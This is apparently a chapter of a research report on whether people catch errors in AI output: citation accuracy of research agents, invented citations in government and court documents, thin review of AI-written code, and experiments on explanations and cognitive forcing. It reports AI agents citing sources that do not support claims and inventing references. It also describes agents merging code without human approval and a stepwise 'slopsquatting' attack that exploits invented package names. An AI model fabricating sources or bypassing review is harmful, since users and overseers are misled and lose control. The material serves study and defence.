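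*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured it for public search and research systems as they stood on 27 August 2025. They asked each system 303 questions and used a language model to split every answer into separate statements and judge whether each source supported each statement. If four of an answer's seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.

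The study gives a range of 40–80%. Among the deep-research agents, the one based on GPT-5 scored 79%, YouChat 72%, Microsoft's Copilot 62% and Perplexity 58%. The score for Google's Gemini agent is uncertain, because the paper gives 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text. Small differences between agents mean little, because the judging model's judgements correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 test judgements).

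Citation accuracy covers only statements that have citations. Perplexity's agent gave about one citation for every five statements, and 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed, compared with 12.5% for the GPT-5 agent.

*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, tested 14 newer models on questions that required research. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, which did best.

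A claim failed the test if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. So a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the claims were false.

The researchers varied how much two models could search by limiting them to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are steps such as running a search or opening a page. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim.

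| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every level, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicks a few to see whether they look right would notice no difference between the best and worst reports.

Errors in AI research reports may arise when an agent combines material from many sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several agents pass notes to one another and a final agent assembles the report. Components that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences sampled, while a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in finished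 reports arose in the agent that assembled them. Roughly 31% of those errors were claims that the agent's notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting the source of a supported claim.

Amani and colleagues found something similar in chat answers, where many claims were supported by pages the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the system had found. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. A missing source is some evidence that a claim is wrong, but far from proof.

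The most recent comparison, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), used a language model to score reports on the quality of their sources and how well these supported the claims. ChatGPT's deep-research agent (running on GPT-6) scored 86 out of 100, Claude's (Claude Opus 5) scored 70, and Gemini's (Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored 46. When people compared pairs of reports on their evidence, the automated method's judgments matched theirs only 59% of the time. The scores suggest that current agents still differ widely, but they can't show how far citation accuracy has risen since 2025, because *CompareDR* does not report it.

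### What the report leaves out

Checking citations can't reveal what a report omits, so measuring omissions requires first deciding what the report should contain. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) uses checklists built from Wikipedia for 144 research tasks, averaging about 300 points per task. The agents saw only the question, not the checklist. Their coverage scores combine how many areas of a topic a report covers with how far it pursues each one. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, at 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%.

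The 43% of points that the best agent left out may not all have mattered. The checklist doesn't separate background details from facts that would change the decision, and few readers would want a report that covered 300 points. Coverage looks much better with shorter lists. Wu and colleagues used about 17 human-reviewed requirements per task, and the agents scored between 70 and 94 out of 100.

DeepTRACE tested whether answers left out one side of an issue, an omission more likely to affect a decision. It asked 168 questions about matters of public debate and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either arguments for or arguments against. The GPT-5 agent's answers were one-sided 55% of the time and Copilot's 95%. The wording of the questions invited this. An agent that literally answers "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" will list only reasons why not.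 But people who already lean one way may well ask such questions. Venkit and colleagues show the GPT-5 agent giving opposite one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so a reader could expose the slant by asking both.

### What it costs to check a report

Suppose a report has 100 cited claims and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes, which may be more time than the reader saved by using the agent.

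Checking a technical claim takes much longer than the two minutes needed to find a date on a web page. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The specialists spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of rechecking. At that rate, checking 100 claims would take a full working week.

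The specialists also missed many errors. They correctly judged only 60.8% of the test claims with known answers that the researchers had hidden among the others. About four in five of these test claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds in which they reviewed evidence gathered by successively better AI checkers and decided whether it was stronger than the existing evidence. One of those checkers, built on GPT-4.1, was right about 83% of claims when it worked alone and cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a 100-claim report.

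Some claims come from an analysis the agent ran itself, so a reader can't check them against a cited source and has to repeat the analysis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

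A reader can instead check a random sample, as in the earlier example of a report with 75 citations. If a share p of an agent's citations is bad, the chance that n random checks find at least one bad citation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking citations becomes less rewarding as reports improve. A reader who checks ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one bad citation if 10% are bad, but only an 18% chance if 2% are bad. The average time needed to find one also rises, from 20 minutes to 100.

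A stricter reader might check ten claims, reject the whole report if any of them is bad, and otherwise use all of it. The last column below shows the average number of bad claims this reader would use per report received, assuming that a check always reveals a bad citation.

| Bad citations | Chance that ten checks find one | Bad claims used, per 100-claim report received |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 0.2 |
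| 10% | 65% | 3.1 |
| 2% | 18% | 1.5 |

When 40% of citations are bad, almost no report passes, so few bad claims get through. When 10% are bad, about a third of reports pass, each with around nine bad claims among the 90 that nobody checked. An agent that improves from 40% to 10% therefore causes this reader to use many more bad claims, though also many more good ones. Improving further to 2% cuts the bad claims in the reports by four-fifths, but only halves the number that the reader uses.

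This is why better reports can be harder to check. It happens only when readers use the sample to decide whether to trust the whole report. A reader who accepts every report without checking benefits fully from each improvement.

### A consultancy report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

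Neither Deloitte's own review nor the department that accepted the report caught the errors. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found them after publication. One of the works was a book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. He recognised the mistake from what he already knew, as a colleague might have done in the case of supplier B.

In October, the department published a corrected version. It disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o, and it dropped the quotation and 14 of the 141 references. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations when their basis was so flawed. If all 14 dropped references were faulty, checking ten references at random before publication would have had about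 a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of them.

### Invented precedents in court

Lawyers have been citing invented cases since at least 2023, when a court penalised a New York attorney in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers had looked for the precedents and couldn't find them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the public database that Suttle mentions, which lists 1,598 cases like *Mata*.

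In most of these cases, somebody caught the errors before the court relied on them. But in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions to refuse the wife's request to reopen the case. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and the judge signed it. Neither the lawyer nor the judge had verified the decisions.

The wife pointed out in her appeal that the decisions were invented. In June 2025, the appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court for a hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The wife had to spend time and money on the appeal to get that hearing. The judges suspected that AI had produced the citations but could not confirm it.

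In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case from the same year, a reader caught the error. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, found one brief persuasive and, without suspecting a problem, looked up the decisions it cited to learn more. Some of them did not exist. He wrote that he had come close to including them in an order, and he made the law firms pay about $31,000.

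### A report on children's health

In May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the *MAHA Report* on chronic disease in children. A presidential order had made the report the first step towards a national strategy, so the government was its main user.

A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not seem to exist. Its reporters had looked up the references and contacted the researchers named in them. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. Other researchers said the report had misdescribed their studies. The Washington Post then found that some references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to links. This strongly suggests that someone had used ChatGPT, though the government did not confirm it.

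The White House called the problems formatting issues and replaced the references the same day. The health department said the substance of the report was unchanged, and the commission published its strategy in September. Seven of the report's roughly 500 sources were invented, so a reader who checked ten at random would have had only about a 13% chance of finding one. The reporters found them because they had a reason to check far more sources.

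### The cases nobody caught

In each of these cases, the people who commissioned or signed the document missed the errors, and somebody outside found them. That pattern partly reflects how cases become known. Like the court database, public scandals leave out errors that someone removed in time. They also leave out errors that nobody has found, so the known cases can't show how many faulty reports people have acted on.

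Invented sources are also overrepresented, because an outsider can prove that a book doesn't exist without knowing much about its subject. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to expose, and an omission is harder still. The measurements above suggest that unsupported claims are much more common than invented pages, but they rarely make the news.

Even people who notice a suspicious reference may not report it. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44% of respondents said they would ignore such a reference or only look into it privately. Of the 30 peer reviewers, 80% had never suspected an invented reference in a paper they reviewed.

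Researchers can avoid part of this bias by searching whole collections of documents instead of waiting for complaints. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes two such searches. One, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, and the rate rose from 2023 onwards. The other estimated that about 147,000 fabricated citations appeared in four collections of research papers in 2025. It counted references that matched nothing in the main databases and subtracted the rate of such references before language models were in use. The searches show how many fabricated citations got past authors and, for many papers, reviewers and editors, but not whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

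## Do developers review AI-written code before they accept it?

Unlike a research report, code can be run to see whether it works, so computers can catch some mistakes in AI-written code before a person reads it. Tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its results with the expected ones, and scanners search the code for known kinds of flaws.

Code can also take effect faster than other advice. A developer can accept a suggestion with a single keystroke, and it then becomes part of a program that a computer will execute. A flawed line of code can be running within minutes, whereas the purchasing manager's mistake caused a loss only after a contract, a delivery and four months.

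Some assistants suggest code as a developer types, but a coding agent can write a whole *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a shared program. The changes take effect only when someone *merges* them into the program, and many teams have a colleague review them first. An agent that can only propose pull requests is an adviser on the shared program, while one that can merge its own changes acts on it directly.

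### Early experiments on security

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot soon after its launch. They gave it 89 unfinished pieces of code and collected 1,689 completed programs, about 40% of which had a security flaw. But they wrote each piece so that an obvious completion could be insecure, so the figure doesn't describe everyday code. The study estimates e, the error rate in the harm formula e × w × (1 − s), for deliberately risky tasks. It doesn't measure w, because no developer decided whether to accept the code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 37% to 27%.

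In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks that involved security. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14, and everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers had no security mistakes.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
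|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

One participant more or less would change a percentage in the right-hand column by 7 points, so those figures are rough. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, participants with the assistant had about half the odds of writing a secure answer, but this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

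On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure. Those who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less, and 87% of the secure answers involved significant edits to its output. Security experience sometimes made people more selective. In the database task, people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for people without it. In the signing task, both groups copied about one output in six.

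Some participants checked the code, but only to see whether it worked. One got a signing function from the assistant, wrote tests for it and submitted it once it passed, although it signed messages insecurely.

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found a much smaller effect on security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions, or small units of code, for a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that suggested short completions, which they could accept by pressing the space bar. The researchers had decided to tolerate a rate of severe flaws per line of code up to 10% higher with the assistant than without it. Among functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program, the assisted students' code stayed within that margin.

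A similar rate of flaws per line can still mean more flaws in total. The assisted students produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the unassisted students produced 139, with 290 severe flaws.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced one memory flaw found in the finished code of 24 assisted students. The assistant suggested code with this flaw 230 times, and the students accepted it 53 times, or 23%. That is far below the follow rates in the puzzle experiments, but the assistant kept repeating the suggestion, and 20 of the 24 students accepted it at least once. A low follow rate per suggestion therefore offers little protection when an assistant repeats the same mistake.

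The difference between the two experiments probably comes mainly from their tasks. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks required specific knowledge, such as which encryption method is safe. In the file task, some people found what they needed by searching the web, and the researchers think people with an assistant may have searched less. The shopping list task required careful handling of memory in C, which students got wrong about as often as the assistant did. The assisted students wrote 60% of their code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of the flaws. Perry and colleagues' only C task showed no clear harm from the assistant either.

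The experiments also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues checked whether each answer was free of security mistakes, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line of code. Both used models now several generations old, so their results show how an assistant can affect security but not how much current assistants affect it.

### When AI writes most of a company's code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026 and found that both output and code review changed. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. That month, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests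 as AI-written.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. If the earlier percentages also describe early 2025, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work in total, but most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

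The AI-written changes got at least as much attention as the others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The growing volume of code seems to have reduced review of all code, whoever wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people also went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

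Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature for the same project. These results, according to He and colleagues, are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't prove that quality held up.

Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. They can instead fix a mistake with a new change. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code. When they did modify it, they were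 more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs, which was not true of human-written code.

A count of reverts is especially likely to miss security flaws. The insecure signing function in Perry and colleagues' experiment did what the participant wanted, so nobody would have had a reason to revert it until an attacker or auditor found the flaw. The count also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

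### Changes with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents for popular open-source projects on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents did most of the recorded reviewing, and a person took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

Many of these projects have little recorded human review of any code, so those figures don't by themselves show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects where the researchers could compare agents with human authors, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'.

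The way people reviewed pull requests differed more between those written by agents and those written by people. Among pull requests that received any review, people did the review without AI help for 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, for example to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all other human comments as review, even a simple "thanks", so these were not necessarily careful assessments.

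Review records don't reliably show whether anyone read the code. The person who asked an agent for a change may have read it before proposing it, even if there is no record of a review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents act through people's accounts, so a person's name on an approval is weak evidence that the person looked at the change.

Review may also depend more on who proposes a change than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted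 for it. For heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, reviewers approved changes faster and with less scrutiny if they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than if they came from core members. For work done without AI, reviewers checked newcomers' changes more closely, as might be expected, because newcomers know a project's code less well.

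People reject many of the agents' proposals. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for fixes that agents proposed. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or its code failed to build or pass its tests. A high rejection rate, like a low follow rate, therefore doesn't show that people can tell good code from bad.

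### Packages that the model invented

Developers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, explain how an attacker can exploit this:

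1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which package names it invents.
2. The attacker uploads malicious code to a registry under one of those names. Anyone can upload a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a similar one, for help with a program, and the answer includes the invented name.
4. The developer installs the package, which now exists, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

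Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented package name, but the attack depends on a model inventing the same name again. The technology news site Slashdot reports that 43% of the invented names recurred across multiple queries.

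Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Some of these names may be unavailable because registries block certain ones.

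So far, few attackers seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them. But the models also recommended at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

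A developer can easily check whether a package exists, but this check fails once an attacker has registered the name the AI invented. It works better for invented citations, because attackers rarely have a reason to create the missing page. To judge a package, the developer has to look at who published it, how long it has existed and what its code does.

Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov measured how often developers install invented packages, but there is some evidence that they do. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented. Spracklen and colleagues report that people downloaded it and that it became part of other software.

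Software can make invented package names less common before a developer sees the answer. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* by giving eight small open models information from the package registries along with each question. This reduced the share of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. Questions that contained made-up names raised the share by up to 45 percentage points, so a developer who misremembers a package name is more likely to get a bad recommendation. They also found that earlier tests had counted modules built into a language as invented packages, so some older rates are probably too high.

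### What automated checks add to human review

Tests are good at catching code that doesn't work. In *Lost at C*, 80 of the assisted students' 204 compiling functions (39%) failed the basic tests. But the tests did almost nothing to filter out security flaws. The functions that passed averaged 2.24 severe flaws each, compared with 2.21 for all the functions that compiled. A test catches a security flaw only if somebody thought to test for it, and a developer who doesn't know that a method is unsafe won't write that test.

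Scanners look for such flaws directly, but they miss some and raise false alarms about others. Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's scanner CodeQL for much of their study, but it sometimes could not determine how much memory a program had set aside, and the researchers had to judge some kinds of flaw by hand. Sandoval and colleagues decided that scanners made too many mistakes of both kinds for their purposes. Three of them read the code together instead, which took 66 person-hours for 63 short programs. Few companies could have experts spend an hour reading every small change, so an imperfect scanner can still be a worthwhile addition to ordinary review.

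AI reviewers can comment on every change, but most studies measure what happens to their comments, not how many flaws they catch. Duma and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments, in which those with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to a change. Other studies they cite found that AI reviewers can add comments without making review any faster. AI can also make the corrections that human reviewers request, which saves time, but a person still has to notice the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

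It is therefore unclear whether the company that He and colleagues studied lost protection when AI took over part of its reviewing. Human review covered 21 percentage points fewer pull requests than before, and AI review covered 65 points more. Suppose human and AI reviewers catch entirely different flaws, and each human review is as careful as before. The AI would then make up for the loss if it caught about a third as many flaws per pull request as a human reviewer does:

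21 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.32

If human and AI reviewers mostly notice the same flaws, the AI would have to do better than that, because many of its reviews would only repeat what a person had already found. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Human reviews had probably become less careful too, since a smaller share of them included a comment. The stable share of reverts is consistent with the AI making up for all this, but the share would also be stable if nobody had noticed the extra flaws yet.

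Companies also differ in whether an AI reviewer can approve a change. *Who Approved This?* notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, so people still decide what to merge. Late in He and colleagues' study, the software company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Those changes no longer had a human step, so the agents that wrote them had become direct agents.

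## Which measures reduce overreliance, and what do they cost?

A firm that keeps a person deciding whether to follow an AI's advice can try to make that person better at catching mistakes. Researchers have tested explanations of the advice, designs that make people think before accepting it, warnings that AI can be wrong, and signals of how reliable each answer is.

A useful measure does more than make people follow less advice altogether. It improves *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

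### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, people should be able to spot bad ones and reject the advice. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so simply accepting more of its advice would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic practice questions for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

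Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a short argument for logic questions. The researchers prepared an argument for every possible answer, so the AI's wrong answers also came with supporting arguments.

People who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks than people who saw only the confidence figure. For beer reviews and logic questions, people with explanations tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

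Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Following an explanation of the answer to a logic question can take as much thought as answering the question, so people may skip it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

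They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. For some participants, it also drew its route on the maze, and when it was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the drawn route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting more advice. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

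People valued these explanations too. In the last experiment, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to check and on explanations for harder mazes. But the simulated AI's explanations always revealed its mistakes, while a language model's explanations often don't. The purchasing manager, for example, found the reasoning for supplier B sound.

### Explanation formats for radiologists

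Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of an explanation matters to experts. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, and every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

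Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, 7.2 points over the group shown only the diagnosis and 9.7 points over the group shown the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. The rates at which radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges below cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong, and the figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis.

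| Format | Model's accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct advice somewhat more often, and the model's advice was also correct more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

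On the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists were 96% accurate with the list and 94% accurate with step-by-step reasoning. But radiologists followed the list's first diagnosis most of the time even when it was wrong, which makes the list look much worse. One possible reason is that a list of five seems complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. Another is that the formats went wrong on different cases, and the list's mistakes may have been more plausible.

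Both longer formats gave radiologists more to read. The step-by-step reasoning ran to about 190 words per case and the list to 209, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Radiologists rated all three as similarly helpful, so a hospital could not have used their ratings to choose a format.

### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model that was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The times below are averages over right and wrong answers.

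| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 82 seconds |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. Sources also added about 21 seconds per question.

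Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the links. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and did not open them. This difference may be partly because the people who opened sources were more careful anyway.

These results are more encouraging than those of the experiments in which invented or random citations raised people's trust, probably because Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. The benefit may therefore be smaller for deep-research agents, whose citations often lead to pages that don't support the claim.

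Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how reliable the model is. Doing so raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the model is right on a share a of questions, the explanation improves overall accuracy when

6.5 × a > 8.7 × (1 − a), so a > 0.57

If a model were right nine times in ten and people followed its answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. With both, they would also follow more of its wrong answers, so sources alone could still be better where a few mistakes would do serious harm.

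Some explanations also contained contradictions that could reveal the model's mistakes. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three of the twelve questions, so these questions may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Such software would not have caught the mistake about supplier B, because the report was consistent.

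### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the idea that people rarely assess each AI recommendation and instead act on a general impression of how good the AI is. To interrupt this habit, the paper borrows *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and think. Applied to AI advice, it means designing the interface to make people think before they see or accept the advice.

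In the experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs. In one, they chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said the AI was processing the image. In the third, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button.

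When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People working without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The reported averages allow a rough estimate of a, their accuracy when the AI was right:

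without forcing: 0.75 × a + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so a ≈ 0.72

with forcing: 0.75 × a + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, so a ≈ 0.67

Forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, because it reduced how often they followed wrong advice by 16 points and right advice by only about 5. But right advice was three times as common, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. At these rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, though the reported averages are too imprecise to give an exact threshold. With a more reliable adviser, forcing would make sense mainly where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

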